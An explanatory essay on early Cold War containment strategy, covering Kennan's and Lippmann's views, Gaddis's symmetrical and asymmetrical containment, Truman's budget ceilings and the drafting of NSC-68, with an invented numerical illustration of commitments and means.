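# Expanding Means and Trimming Commitments in Cold War Containment

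## Containment and the limits on American power, 1946 to 1950

Containment was the American policy, from 1947, of stopping Soviet expansion without either general war or appeasement. It lasted in some form until the Cold War ended, and every president in that period faced the same problem. The United States had to meet its commitments (the places, allies and aims a government undertakes to protect or achieve) with limited means: money, forces, skills and the authority to use them. A government whose commitments outgrow its means can expand the means, or it can accept a limit and choose where and how to respond. In a Hoover Institution essay looking back on his work, the historian John Lewis Gaddis calls the first policy symmetrical containment and the second asymmetrical containment. For much of the late 1940s, the Truman administration took a third course, leaving its commitments larger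 than its means and hoping that nobody would test them.

| President | In office | Usual name of the policy | In brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Truman | 1945–1953 | Truman Doctrine and Marshall Plan (1947); NSC-68 (1950) | Aid to threatened countries, then a large military buildup |
| Dwight Eisenhower | 1953–1961 | New Look (1953) | Smaller ground forces, more reliance on nuclear weapons |
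| John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson | 1961–1969 | Flexible response | Forces fit for every level of conflict |
| Richard Nixon, Gerald Ford | 1969–1977 | Détente | Arms control talks with Moscow, an opening to China |
| Jimmy Carter | 1977–1981 | Carter Doctrine (1980) | A pledge to defend the Persian Gulf |
| Ronald Reagan | 1981–1989 | Reagan Doctrine | Higher defense spending, aid to anti-communist rebels |

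### From alliance to rivalry

American planners assumed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would keep working together after the war through the United Nations. In *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949*, the official history of the heads of the American armed services, Condit (1996) traces how that assumption failed. By the end of 1945, communist-dominated governments held power across much of Eastern Europe, most of it under Red Army occupation. The occupying powers could not agree on a peace treaty for Germany, and after their foreign ministers deadlocked in Moscow in early 1947, each side continued rebuilding its own part of the country.

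Britain, meanwhile, was running out of money. It could no longer pay for aid to Greece, whose government was fighting a communist insurgency, or to Turkey, which kept its whole army mobilized under Soviet pressure. On March 12, 1947, Truman asked Congress to take over the aid. He framed the request far more broadly than the two countries required, saying that American policy must be to support free peoples resisting subjugation by armed minorities or outside pressure. This pledge, which had no geographical limit, became known as the Truman Doctrine.

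Most of the forces that might have backed containment had gone home. Condit counts more than 12 million Americans in uniform in June 1945 and fewer than 1.6 million two years later. The 97 ground divisions that existed when Japan surrendered had shrunk to 12, all understrength, and occupation duty tied down eight of the Army's ten. General George Marshall, by then secretary of state, later described the position as "playing with fire while we have nothing with which to put it out." Congress let the draft lapse less than three weeks after Truman's speech.

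### Kennan's strategy

The reasoning behind containment came largely from George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow. In February 1946 the State Department asked the embassy to explain Soviet conduct, and Kennan replied with the Long Telegram (1946). He traced Soviet hostility to conditions inside Russia. Its rulers had always felt insecure, and they needed a menacing outside world to justify their dictatorship, so no concession from abroad would satisfy them. But he thought the danger was limited, because Soviet leaders followed no fixed plan, avoided unnecessary risks, usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, and were much weaker than the West. An opponent with enough force would rarely have to use it if it showed that it was ready to. He concluded that the United States could solve the problem without a general war, and that much would depend on the health of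 Western societies, since communism gained strength from their troubles.

The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out that the telegram does not use the word "containment". The word appeared in July 1947, when *Foreign Affairs* published *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947) under the signature "X". According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997), Kennan had set out to write a psychological analysis of the Soviet leadership, not a strategy or operational plan, but readers found a strategy in it.

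Kennan argued that Soviet leaders believed history was on their side, so they could afford to wait and a single defeat would not discourage them. Occasional bursts of Western resolve would therefore be useless, and the West had to resist steadily, applying "counter-force" at constantly shifting geographical and political points. But he thought time also worked against the Soviet system, because its people were exhausted, its economy was lopsided, and it had no tested way of handing power from one leader to the next. If the West held firm for ten or fifteen years, Soviet frustration would have to end in either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power. Kennan thought this decay was a strong possibility, but conceded that nobody could prove or disprove it.

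The article did not rank places by importance, though Kennan had such a ranking. Dickinson College's *Containment Doctrine*, a set of course notes, lists his five vital centers of power, the places with the industry to sustain a modern war: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only one of the five was in Soviet hands. As long as the other four stayed out of Soviet control, the Soviet Union could not overturn the balance of power, whatever happened elsewhere. In theory, the ranking made containment affordable by separating vital interests, whose loss would endanger the United States, from peripheral ones, whose loss it could bear.

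Kennan also preferred economic means to military ones, and the Marshall Plan shows why. In early 1947 the pressing danger in Western Europe was economic collapse, which local communist parties could exploit without a Soviet invasion. In a speech at Harvard that June, Marshall offered American aid on condition that the Europeans work out for themselves what they needed. Sixteen countries drew up a joint program, and Congress approved the American share in April 1948. The administration had also offered aid to the Soviet Union, but required it to disclose its finances and expected it to refuse, which it did. Kennan, who by then directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, counted the refusal as a gain. In a 1948 paper that Condit summarizes, his staff argued that the offer had forced Moscow either to let its satellites trade with the West or to make them give up the aid at heavy cost.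 The staff believed this strain had contributed to Yugoslavia's break with Moscow the same year.

Spending reflected the preference for economic aid more closely than in any later budget. Truman's budget message of January 1949 puts fiscal 1949 spending at $7.2 billion for international affairs, most of it for European recovery, and $11.8 billion for defense. Even so, Kennan's strategy had a military side. *Mr X and Containment*, a dissenting study, finds that as early as 1942 he was writing about how far the United States should let the Soviet Union expand in Eastern and Central Europe, and that he believed air power made it feasible to guarantee the region's security. The telegram also assumes that the Soviet Union's adversary has sufficient force. Kennan put economic aid first because he judged a Soviet attack unlikely, and aid would have been a poor response to one.

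### Lippmann's objection

Walter Lippmann, perhaps the most prominent American journalist of the day, replied to the "X" article within months in *The Cold War* (1947). He agreed that the Soviet Union would expand unless American power stopped it, but argued that containment would misuse that power by committing the United States to respond wherever the Soviets pushed. He thought this would let Moscow choose the place, the time and the weapons, perhaps for fifteen years.

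The longer text that *Foreign Affairs* reprinted in 1987, also titled *The Cold War*, gives Lippmann's reasons for thinking the United States especially unsuited to such a contest. The constitutional problem was that the State Department would need money and troops always at hand to meet every probe in time, and Congress would not grant such open-ended authority. If the president went back to Congress for each crisis, help would arrive late and in too small a quantity. The military problem was that American strength lay in the speed and range of sea and air forces, while fighting in the interior of Eurasia would require infantry, and the United States had no infantry reserve comparable to Russia's. Containment would also bring in weak allies along the Soviet border. Lippmann regarded a weak ally as a liability, and he feared that supporting many of them would drain resources from Western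 Europe, where American interests were greatest. He expected the Americans to tire of the contest before the Russians did.

Lippmann's criticism rested on a principle he had developed during the war. Patrick Porter, in *Beyond the American Century*, describes it as solvency, meaning that a country should keep its commitments within its power and hold a surplus in reserve. Lippmann saw no such reserve in Kennan's plan, which he thought would work only if the Soviet Union weakened on schedule and the United States made no serious mistakes.

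Lippmann himself proposed negotiating the withdrawal of the Soviet, American and British armies from continental Europe. Once the Red Army had gone home, it could return only by open invasion, which the threat of American air and sea attack could deter. The plan's obvious weakness was that Stalin had to agree to leave. Lippmann proposed to persuade him through mounting pressure and patient diplomacy, but Western governments did not wait to find out whether this would work. By the end of 1949 they had founded both the North Atlantic alliance and a separate West German state.

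Kennan agreed with more of Lippmann's critique than Lippmann knew. The historian Fredrik Logevall, in a review that Larison quotes in *Kennan and the Pitfalls of Containment*, writes that Kennan found himself accepting much of Lippmann's interpretation, including the need to distinguish core areas from peripheral ones. Porter goes further, arguing that both men wanted selective containment and quarreled because Kennan's writing was ambiguous. Lippmann's essay supports this. He praised two policies, the Marshall Plan and Marshall's refusal to enter the Chinese civil war, and contrasted them with the doctrine of "X". Gaddis, in the Hoover Institution essay, names an economic response in Europe and neglect of China as the substance of Kennan's own strategy. Lippmann's reading of the published article was still fair, because Kennan had written that the United States should confront the Russians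 "at every point" where they showed signs of encroaching, and the public had no access to the staff papers in which he was more selective.

### China and the budget ceiling

In China, the administration had to decide whether to be selective about its commitments. American policy after 1945 called for a strong, united and democratic China as one of the world's great powers. American ships and aircraft moved the armies of the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, into position as Japan surrendered, and Marshall spent a year trying to broker a coalition between Chiang and the communists under Mao Zedong. By the time he gave up, in January 1947, the United States had some commitment to the Nationalists. Saving Chiang by force would have taken a large army on the Asian mainland, but the United States had only two Army divisions in reserve at home.

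The government therefore let the commitment shrink. It continued some aid but kept its troops out of the war as the Nationalists went on losing through 1949. In Kennan's terms, China was a peripheral interest, with a vast population but without the industry to threaten the United States, and Japan was the Asian country that mattered. In a speech in January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense line that left out both Taiwan and Korea. Lippmann admired the speech, but within six months Truman had sent troops to Korea.

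The shortage of means was partly Truman's own choice. Each year he set a ceiling on military spending based on what he thought the economy could support, and the services had to plan within it. Defense spending came to $10.9 billion in fiscal 1948, and the January 1949 message projected $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950, about a third of the federal budget. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, had asked for around $18 billion for that year and got $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. For fiscal 1951 Truman set the ceiling at $13 billion. He told Congress that he wanted a level of strength the country could sustain for years "without excessive strain on our productive resources." He also faced a deficit after Congress cut taxes over his veto, and he wanted $4 billion in new revenue to close it.

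Forrestal thought the procedure was backward and wanted the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defense policy, to begin with the threats and the country's objectives and derive the forces from them. The council's staff produced such a paper in 1948 but included a warning against spending so much that it permanently damaged the economy. The Joint Chiefs replied that November, reminding Forrestal that commitments which might require armed force were already "very greatly in excess of our present ability to fulfill them." Their war plans reflected this shortfall, and Condit writes that in a general war the strategy conceded the initial loss of Western Europe and eastern Asia.

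A president could accept such a plan because only the United States had the atomic bomb. American intelligence in 1948 believed that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe, and the Middle East as far as Cairo, within six months. It also believed that Soviet leaders did not currently intend to try, and an invasion would have exposed their own cities to atomic attack. Analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would not be able to mount serious air attacks on the United States with atomic and other weapons of mass destruction before 1955. The American monopoly gave less protection than it appeared to, at least at first. In mid-1947, none of the nine bomber groups assigned to deliver the bombs was fully manned or operational.

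### The events of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device on August 29, 1949, and Truman told the public on September 23. Mao proclaimed the People's Republic of China in Beijing on October 1, and by December Chiang's government had fled to Taiwan. The United States had relied on the bomb to protect commitments that its ground forces could not defend. As the Soviets built their own arsenal, the bomb would make up for less of that shortfall each year. The loss of China, which Kennan had treated as bearable in his ranking, brought accusations at home of weakness and betrayal.

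Truman did not immediately raise the ceiling. On October 29, five weeks after announcing the Soviet test, he signed the defense appropriation for fiscal 1950 and ordered the secretary of defense to hold back more than $615 million that Congress had added for the Air Force. In his statement, also at the Truman Library, he explained that new aircraft would need crews, maintenance and eventually replacements, and that the Army and Navy would then have to grow to match. Historians still dispute how much the two shocks of that autumn contributed to the rearmament that followed. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* credits Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor at the Policy Planning Staff, with the leading role in that review. His group delivered its report, NSC-68, in April and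 called for a large military buildup.

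## Gaddis's distinction between symmetrical and asymmetrical containment

To ask for a large buildup, Nitze's group had to assume that the economy could support much more than Truman's ceiling allowed. Gaddis made this disagreement central to his history of American policy, *Strategies of containment* (1982). For most of the strategies he describes, one chapter explains what policymakers thought they were doing and a second describes what happened when they tried it. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the 2005 edition, which extends the history through Reagan, Gaddis judges each administration by how well it connected its objectives to its resources.

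### From a belief about means to a form of response

Merritt (1988), in *Book Analysis of Containing the Soviet Union*, quotes Gaddis's summary of the pattern. When American policymakers have thought their means could expand, they have tended to define the country's interests more broadly, and their perception of threat has broadened as well. When they have thought their means were limited, they have had to separate vital interests from peripheral ones, and have ended up with "a somewhat less apocalyptic perception of threat." With the resulting response added, the argument has four steps: a belief about whether means can grow, a ranking of interests (or the lack of one), a view of which threats the country must meet, and a way of meeting them.

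This reverses the order Forrestal wanted, in which the threats came first. Gaddis thinks it is roughly what happens, even in administrations that believe they are starting from the threat. Merritt takes this to imply that forces inside the United States may have shaped containment as much as anything the Soviet Union did. The passage he quotes describes a tendency, though, and the influence could also run the other way, because a badly frightened government has a reason to persuade itself that it can afford more.

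Symmetrical containment assumes that means can grow. In 1950 that belief drew on Keynesian economics, in which government spending can enlarge the economy that pays for it by putting idle workers and factories to use. According to Reason's *Foreign Policy* (1983), a libertarian review of Gaddis's book, Gaddis shows that the idea came from liberal civilian advisers who wanted to manage the domestic economy this way, not from the Pentagon. The review also directly blames Keynesian economics for the jump in military spending in the early 1950s, which gives too little weight to the Korean War.

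A government ranks its interests to decide what it can go without. If it expects to afford everything, it has much less reason to rank them, and any place where communists might gain becomes worth defending. Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)*, a page of course notes, observes that the policy paper NSC-68 in effect defined global threats as national interests, and describes its approach as perimeter defense, meaning that the United States would hold a whole line instead of selected strongpoints. The United States would then have to meet every challenge on the line, however small, where it occurred and in roughly the form it took, since a weaker answer would fail and a much stronger one might start a general war. It would therefore need troops for limited wars and nuclear forces for general war at the same time.

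Asymmetrical containment starts from the belief that the economy, or the taxpayer, will bear only so much spending. Gaddis cites Senator Robert Taft, a leading Republican, who held that there was "a definite limit" to what a government could spend in peacetime without giving up a free economy. Such a limit forces policymakers to rank their interests, and Kennan's five centers of industrial power are the clearest example. *The Two Faces of American Diplomacy*, Gewen's 1982 review of the book, calls this outlook "particularist" and Nitze's "universalist." Fewer developments count as threats, too. Kennan was prepared to tolerate some communist victories because he expected independent communist governments to quarrel with Moscow, as Yugoslavia's had. He wanted to contain Soviet power, and a communist state that Moscow did not control might even help.

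The strategy is called asymmetrical because a government with limited means does not have to answer a challenge in kind. In a passage reproduced in Dickinson College's *Symmetry and Asymmetry* (2024), Gaddis describes Kennan's approach as applying one's own strengths against the adversary's weaknesses, without trying to match all of the adversary's capabilities. The United States did this with the Marshall Plan by using money, which it had in far greater supply than infantry.

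The term "asymmetrical" covers two different policies. Merritt defines an asymmetrical response as one that a government makes only when the threatened interest is vital, the conditions are favorable and the means are available, so the government declines some challenges. In his Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis also applies the term to answering aggression in one place with a different instrument, such as a nuclear threat, somewhere else. A government that does this still means to protect the place under attack, and has found a less expensive way to try.

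### What each type costs

A government that promises to respond wherever its opponent moves lets that opponent choose where to fight. Lippmann raised this objection against Kennan in 1947, but it applies more strongly to Kennan's successors, and Gaddis treats Vietnam as the proof. Johnson believed that American means could expand as needed and that North Vietnam's could not. He was unwilling to escalate sharply or to withdraw, so the United States stayed in a war whose nature and extent Hanoi controlled at every stage.

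Symmetrical containment also has no natural limit on spending. Merritt reports that Gaddis contrasts officials who let the requirements of containment determine what the country spends with officials who first decide what it can spend. The first group's budget depends partly on how many challenges the opponent chooses to make. The list of interests can also grow without any action by the opponent. In 1965 Johnson warned that if the Americans were driven out of Vietnam, no nation could have the same confidence in American protection again. Gaddis reads this as a sign that credibility, the degree to which others believe a promise or threat will be carried out, had itself become an interest to defend. If that is right, ranking places by importance loses most of its purpose, because abandoning even a minor one weakens the promise to all the others.

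In practice, the country's means had a limit, which it discovered late. Gewen quotes Johnson declaring that the richest nation in history could spend whatever its safety required, then describes Vietnam as exhausting that nation economically, militarily and politically.

Asymmetrical containment has the opposite weakness, because a place the government has written off may turn out to matter. Gaddis's example is South Korea, which lay outside Acheson's defense line and was peripheral by Kennan's industrial test. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, Kennan still supported defending the South. He feared that a success for Moscow there would damage the American position in almost every other theater of the conflict. Merritt notes that Kennan had accepted the defense of Greece in 1947 on similar grounds, because of the psychological effect its loss might have on Western Europe and Japan.

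For Gaddis, Korea shows that an apparently peripheral place can become vital in circumstances nobody foresaw. Bill Evers, in his review in Reason, is harsher on Kennan. He points out that Kennan also called for American military intervention in Greece, Italy and Taiwan, and concludes that his scheme had "no built-in resistance to globalism." Evers is more convincing. South Korea had no more industry after the invasion than before it, but the conclusion that allies and enemies might draw from its fall had changed. A worried official can make an argument from such conclusions about nearly any place. A ranking by industrial capacity leaves them out, so a government using it cannot tell when to ignore them. Kennan's reasoning about Korea in 1950 is fairly close to Johnson's about Vietnam in 1965.

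The other drawback of asymmetrical containment appears during a crisis, when a government that has economized on local forces may have to choose between escalating and doing nothing. *Strategic Opposites*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on strategy, describes two kinds of deterrence that help show why. Deterrence by denial means convincing an enemy that an attack will fail, usually by having enough forces on the spot. Deterrence by reprisal means conceding that the enemy can take what he wants but convincing him that he will lose more than he gains. Reprisal needs fewer forces at the point of attack, which appeals to a government short of money. But even a successful reprisal may come after the defender has suffered serious damage, and a government that would rather not carry it out has few other options. Denial also has a weakness, since an enemy who suffers no penalty for failing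 may keep testing the defenses. The manual therefore recommends using the two together.

### The administrations, and why they alternated

Gaddis identifies five strategies between 1947 and the late 1970s and sorts them as follows.

| Strategy | Type | Belief about means | Preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kennan's containment (Truman, 1947–1949) | Asymmetrical | Limited | Economic aid in Europe, little effort in China |
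| NSC-68 (Truman, 1950–1953) | Symmetrical | Expandable, since defense spending would stimulate the economy | Forces able to respond anywhere |
| New Look (Eisenhower, 1953–1961) | Asymmetrical | Limited, with deficits a danger in themselves | Nuclear threats, alliances, covert action |
| Flexible response (Kennedy and Johnson, 1961–1969) | Symmetrical | Expandable as needed | An answer at the level of the challenge |
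| Détente (Nixon and Ford, 1969–1977) | Asymmetrical | Limited, especially after Vietnam | Arms talks, the opening to China, economic inducements to Moscow |

The first row fits Kennan's papers better than Truman's conduct. Truman let the commitment to China shrink, but elsewhere he maintained commitments that his forces could not meet. Gaddis writes that the administration "largely" implemented Kennan's strategy, which is a fair description of where the money went but overstates how well commitments and forces balanced.

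The other rows simplify as well. The U.S. Marine Corps manual treats symmetry as a matter of degree and uses the same two presidents as examples. Eisenhower's threat of nuclear retaliation was asymmetrical in military terms, but his national strategy relied on deterrence much as the Soviets' did. Kennedy set out to match Soviet strength with strength but also exploited the West's economic and political advantages. The manual uses the terms more loosely than Gaddis does. It considers only whether the two sides pursue similar ends by similar means, and its examples include guerrillas, terrorists and Gandhi. Gaddis's categories depend on what an administration believed about its own budget, and he meant them only as a generalization about these governments. Carter does not fit neatly. Gewen reports that Gaddis saw his policy as a more confused version of Kissinger's détente, and Carter began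 to raise military spending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Reagan departed from the pattern altogether, since he thought means were expandable but still chose where to compete.

The alternation in the table follows from the drawbacks of each strategy. A symmetrical strategy tends to fail in an expensive war that the government can neither win nor leave, and the obvious remedy is to set a limit and stop fighting on the opponent's terms. An asymmetrical strategy tends to fail through a crisis in a neglected place, or through a threat so large that people doubt the president would carry it out. The obvious remedy is then more forces of more kinds, which requires an argument that the country can afford them. Critics of the current strategy can therefore point to a recent failure, while the failures of the strategy they prefer are some years old.

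Elections sharpened this. In Gaddis's account, as Merritt summarizes it, Eisenhower exploited the Democrats' vulnerability over Korea with his New Look, Kennedy's policy grew out of Democratic criticism of Eisenhower's dependence on nuclear weapons, and Nixon reacted to Johnson's overcommitment in Vietnam. Three of the four changes of type in the table came with a change of party in the White House. The fourth, in 1950, came under a sitting president after two shocks from abroad. A new administration spent much of its term adjusting its campaign positions to what it could do.

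Gaddis thought these later arguments were "little more than reruns" of the one between Kennan and Nitze, who remained friends though each was alarmed by the other's recommendations. He ended the 1982 edition by suggesting a blend of the two schools. Gewen doubted that anyone could produce one, because he thought the dilemmas might be inherent in foreign policy. His doubt is reasonable where the two approaches require opposite choices about the same budget, as when a president decides how large an army to keep.

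### An illustration with five places

The choices are easier to distinguish in an invented example than in the historical cases. In this example, a government has promised to protect five places that each need 10 units of local defense, but it has only 25 of the 50 units required. A place with its full 10 units always holds, and a place with no protection falls if anyone challenges it.

The government can expand its means by raising the budget to 50 units and defending all five places. It can trim its commitments by announcing that three places are no longer its concern and defending the other two for 20 units. Or it can use a cheaper substitute for defense, defending two places for 20 units and spending the last 5 on a threat of retaliation that is supposed to cover the other three.

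Suppose that an opponent challenges each of those three places once, and that the threat holds with a probability of 0.8 each time, independently. The expected loss under the threat is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 places. The probability that all three hold is 0.8³, or 0.512, so the chance of losing at least one is about 49 percent.

| Choice | Units spent | Places promised protection | Expected places lost | Chance of a broken promise |
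| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand means | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trim commitments | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Substitute a threat | 25 | 5 | 0.6 | About 49% |

The threat costs the government 5 units and saves, on average, 2.4 of the three exposed places. That is about 2 units per place saved, compared with 10 units for each place defended with troops. Moving from the threat to full local defense costs another 25 units and saves only the remaining 0.6 places, or roughly 42 units per place. A budget director who looked only at these averages would substitute the threat for troops.

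The averages leave out what happens when the threat fails. If someone attacks a place the government has promised to protect, the government must either carry out the punishment it threatened, which may mean a much larger war, or publicly let the promise lapse. The budget of 25 units includes neither outcome. The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. Suppose the opponent tries the three places one after another, and a single failure exposes the threat as a bluff, so that it protects nothing afterward. The chance of at least one loss is still 49 percent, but expected losses rise from 0.6 places to about 1.05.

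Trimming gives up more places but carries much less of this risk. If the opponent takes all three places that the government dropped, the government loses only what it had already decided it could bear to lose, and it breaks no promise. The harm comes early, as angry allies and accusations of weakness at home, and the government knows roughly how large it will be. The danger, as in Korea, is that the government discovers that one of the three places matters after all. Defending that place would take 10 units, and only 5 remain.

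Expansion also tacitly assumes that the list stays at five places. If the larger budget encourages officials to take on two more, as Gaddis's argument about broadening interests would predict, the requirement rises to 70 units and the government is short again.

Trimming and substituting both fit under a spending limit, and Gaddis's term "asymmetrical" covers both, so the label alone does not show whether an administration reduced its commitments. The Truman administration trimmed in China in 1949, while Eisenhower mostly substituted. Merritt cites a parallel account by the political scientist Robert Osgood, who saw American policy swinging between "augmentation and retrenchment" while the country's security interests kept expanding. In that account retrenchment means reducing the cost of involvement, which a government can do without giving up any allies. Terry Deibel, who edited a volume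 on containment with Gaddis, counted the Eisenhower years among three periods after 1945 in which the United States created new alliances. Eisenhower cut the ground forces while he and Dulles, his secretary of state, committed the United States to defending more countries.

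## NSC-68 and rearmament to match worldwide commitments

NSC-68, which Nitze's group finished in April 1950, was the Truman administration's case for expanding its means. The inquiry behind it began on January 5, when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the National Security Council ordered an appraisal of American commitments and risks in relation to the country's actual and potential military power. Such an appraisal could have led to a recommendation for fewer commitments. Truman shifted the emphasis to Soviet nuclear weapons on January 31, when he asked Acheson and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, to reexamine the country's objectives and war plans in light of the atomic bombs that the Soviet Union was probably building and the hydrogen bomb that it might build.

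*NSC-68* (Drew 1994) reprints the paper itself, the later versions that added programs and costs, and Nitze's 1993 lecture about it. The government kept the text secret until 1975, so the public debates over American strategy in the 1950s and 1960s took place without it.

### From Soviet aims to American forces

NSC-68 began with the distribution of power. Two world wars had ruined Germany and Japan and weakened Britain and France, leaving the United States and the Soviet Union as the only great centers of power. In earlier centuries, a coalition could always outmatch a state trying to dominate the rest. NSC-68 warned that one more large Soviet gain might make such a coalition impossible.

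According to NSC-68, Soviet leaders wanted first to keep absolute power at home and then to secure the areas they already controlled. These two aims led to a third, expansion, because a dictatorship could not feel safe while free societies existed as an example to its subjects. The United States was the main obstacle to that expansion and therefore the main enemy. NSC-68 accepted Kennan's view that Soviet leaders had been cautious so far, but treated their caution as only a calculation. It argued that if they came to believe a single blow could bring down the United States, nothing in their doctrine or past conduct would stop them from striking.

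The danger therefore depended on Soviet capabilities. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and would have 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* calls the last of these a critical date. It assumes for planning purposes that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs would reach their targets, so about 100 of the 200 would hit American cities and bases. Its conclusions warn that within four or five years the Soviet Union could deliver a surprise atomic attack of great weight. *NSC 68* acknowledges that the estimate covered only the plants that American intelligence knew of or could deduce.

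The Soviet atomic threat created a need for more infantry because the United States had been relying on its own atomic bombs to make up for a shortage of ground forces. Once Soviet bombers could retaliate with atomic weapons, a president would hesitate to start an atomic war over a limited attack, and Moscow could take territory a piece at a time. Each time, the United States would have to choose between giving way and fighting a global war. NSC-68 therefore called for forces that could defeat limited attacks where they occurred. It also opposed any promise not to use atomic weapons first, because allies without enough conventional forces to protect them would think the United States was abandoning them.

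The argument up to this point is compatible with Kennan's ranking of American interests, but NSC-68 abandoned that ranking in two places. The better known is a passage on the conflict between freedom and slavery, which states that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere." Its example was Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized power in February 1948. Judged by industrial capacity, the takeover changed little, since NSC-68 conceded that the country's resources had already been at Soviet disposal. It counted the destruction of Czechoslovakia's free institutions as a greater loss than the material one. If a government measures losses this way, each free country matters about as much as any other, and the loss of any of them is unacceptable.

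The second passage, in the chapter on military strength, gets less attention but did more to settle the budget. NSC-68 acknowledged a sharp disparity between American strength and American commitments, which was the Joint Chiefs' complaint of 1948. It then argued that the world situation, not commitments alone, should determine how strong the country needed to be. By that standard, trimming commitments no longer closes the gap, because dropping an ally leaves the Soviet Union as strong as before and so saves nothing. The threat determines both what the country must defend and how much it must spend.

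NSC-68 kept some of the language of priorities. It referred to "essential allied areas," did not require the country to match the Soviet Union weapon for weapon, and called for forces that the country could sustain over the long run. But its list of areas needing an adequate defense gave little guidance on what to cut, since it included the United States and Canada, Britain and Western Europe, Alaska, the western Pacific, Africa, the Near and Middle East, and the long sea and air routes to all of them.

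### The four courses of action

Nitze's group considered four policies: continuing with existing programs, withdrawing into isolation, starting a war, and building up quickly. They recommended the fourth.

NSC-68 predicted that continuing existing policies would fail slowly and eventually leave the United States isolated. It held that American strength was growing, but Soviet strength was growing faster, and that allies who noticed would drift toward neutrality. The United States would then give ground a little at a time "until we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest."

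NSC-68 granted that deliberate isolation had a superficial appeal, because it would reduce commitments to match capabilities, but rejected it for two reasons. The first was moral. Americans would feel guilty about abandoning their friends, and some would accept peace on Soviet terms while others demanded a regimented garrison state. The second was that capabilities are relative. A Soviet Union left alone would soon dominate most of Eurasia and acquire a potential "far superior to our own," so the United States would be weaker even if it spent as much as before.

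This second reply is the most important argument in NSC-68 against trimming commitments, but the paper's own figures support it only in part. NSC-68 put annual output at $250 billion for the United States, $84 billion for its European allies, $65 billion for the Soviet Union and $21 billion for the Soviet satellites. If Moscow had taken over all the European allies with their economies intact, the combined output would have been $170 billion, still about a third less than American output. West Germany and Japan would have added to that total, and the enlarged Soviet bloc would have had about three times the American population. A Soviet government would also have spent far more of its output on arms. This prospect was alarming enough to justify defending Western Europe and Japan, but it has little bearing on places without industry, which would have added almost nothing to the Soviet total.

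NSC-68 compared four courses of action, and the only one that reduced commitments was withdrawal to the Western Hemisphere. It left out Kennan's selective containment, which distinguished vital interests from peripheral ones, and so did not have to explain what was wrong with it. Parts of the paper imply that the loss of weak countries would frighten strong ones, but the comparison of the four courses does not make that argument.

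NSC-68 argued against a preventive war. The United States could launch a powerful atomic attack, but the paper did not expect it to force a Soviet surrender, and Soviet troops would probably occupy Western Europe anyway. A surprise attack would also disgust many Americans and even more Europeans, which would make it difficult to build a stable order afterward.

NSC-68 called for a rapid buildup of political, economic and military strength. The program had eleven parts, including large increases in military spending and in arms for allies, a smaller increase in economic aid, civil defense, more intelligence work, and covert operations to encourage unrest in selected Soviet satellites. The last two parts were cuts in other federal spending and higher taxes. Negotiation with Moscow would mostly wait until the United States was stronger, because any agreement reached in 1950 would reflect American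 weakness. The buildup was also meant to frustrate Soviet leaders until the Soviet system itself changed. Kennan had hoped for the same change but expected to achieve it with fewer soldiers.

### Why the paper carried no price

NSC-68 does not estimate the cost of this program. It says the program would be costly and that "budgetary considerations will need to be subordinated" to the country's survival as an independent nation. Nitze recalled in 1993 that he had expected the military budget to roughly triple, to about $40 billion a year for four or five years. In his budget message, Truman had just proposed spending $42.4 billion on the entire federal government in fiscal 1951 (Truman Library, 1950).

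Acheson told Nitze to leave the cost estimate out of NSC-68. By Nitze's account, Acheson thought the government should first decide on the right policy, without regard to domestic economic considerations, and then deal separately with how to carry it out. This was a reasonable argument, close to what Forrestal had wanted in 1948. Leaving out the estimate also suited Acheson's purposes. He later wrote that he had meant the paper to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision that officials would then carry out, and a figure three times the current budget would have started an argument about cost. Nitze disputed part of this, maintaining that the drafters were writing a thorough assessment for the president and had left public persuasion for later. But Drew quotes Nitze asking for "a gospel which lends itself to preaching" at a drafting meeting in March 1950, and the group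 discussed recruiting prominent citizens to restate the paper in simple sentences.

Johnson was the immediate obstacle. He had promised Truman to keep within the $13 billion ceiling and regarded the exercise as a plot between the State Department and the armed services to break it. He required all contacts between the two to go through his office, and on March 22 he refused to sit through a briefing on the draft. Nitze remembered that the officers working for Johnson were so used to the ceiling that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. At first they asked for a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships. Johnson signed the finished paper because Acheson, the three service secretaries and all of the Joint Chiefs had already endorsed it.

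An official deciding whether to defend a place normally compares its worth with the cost of defending it. NSC-68 made worth difficult to judge by treating a defeat anywhere as a defeat everywhere, and because it included no budget, Truman could not judge the cost either. On April 12, five days after receiving the paper, he sent it to the National Security Council without endorsing it and asked for a clearer account of the programs and their probable cost. He also brought the budget director and his economic advisers into the review.

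### From estimates to approval

| Version (1950) | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSC-68 | April 7, circulated April 14 | Recommends a buildup, with no costs |
| NSC-68/1 | September 21 | Sets out programs and gives costs |
| NSC-68/2 | September 30 | Records Truman's approval of the conclusions but not the costs |
| NSC-68/3 | December 8 | Revises the programs, with no cost for the armed forces |
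| NSC-68/4 | December 14 | Records Truman's approval of the programs as a working guide |

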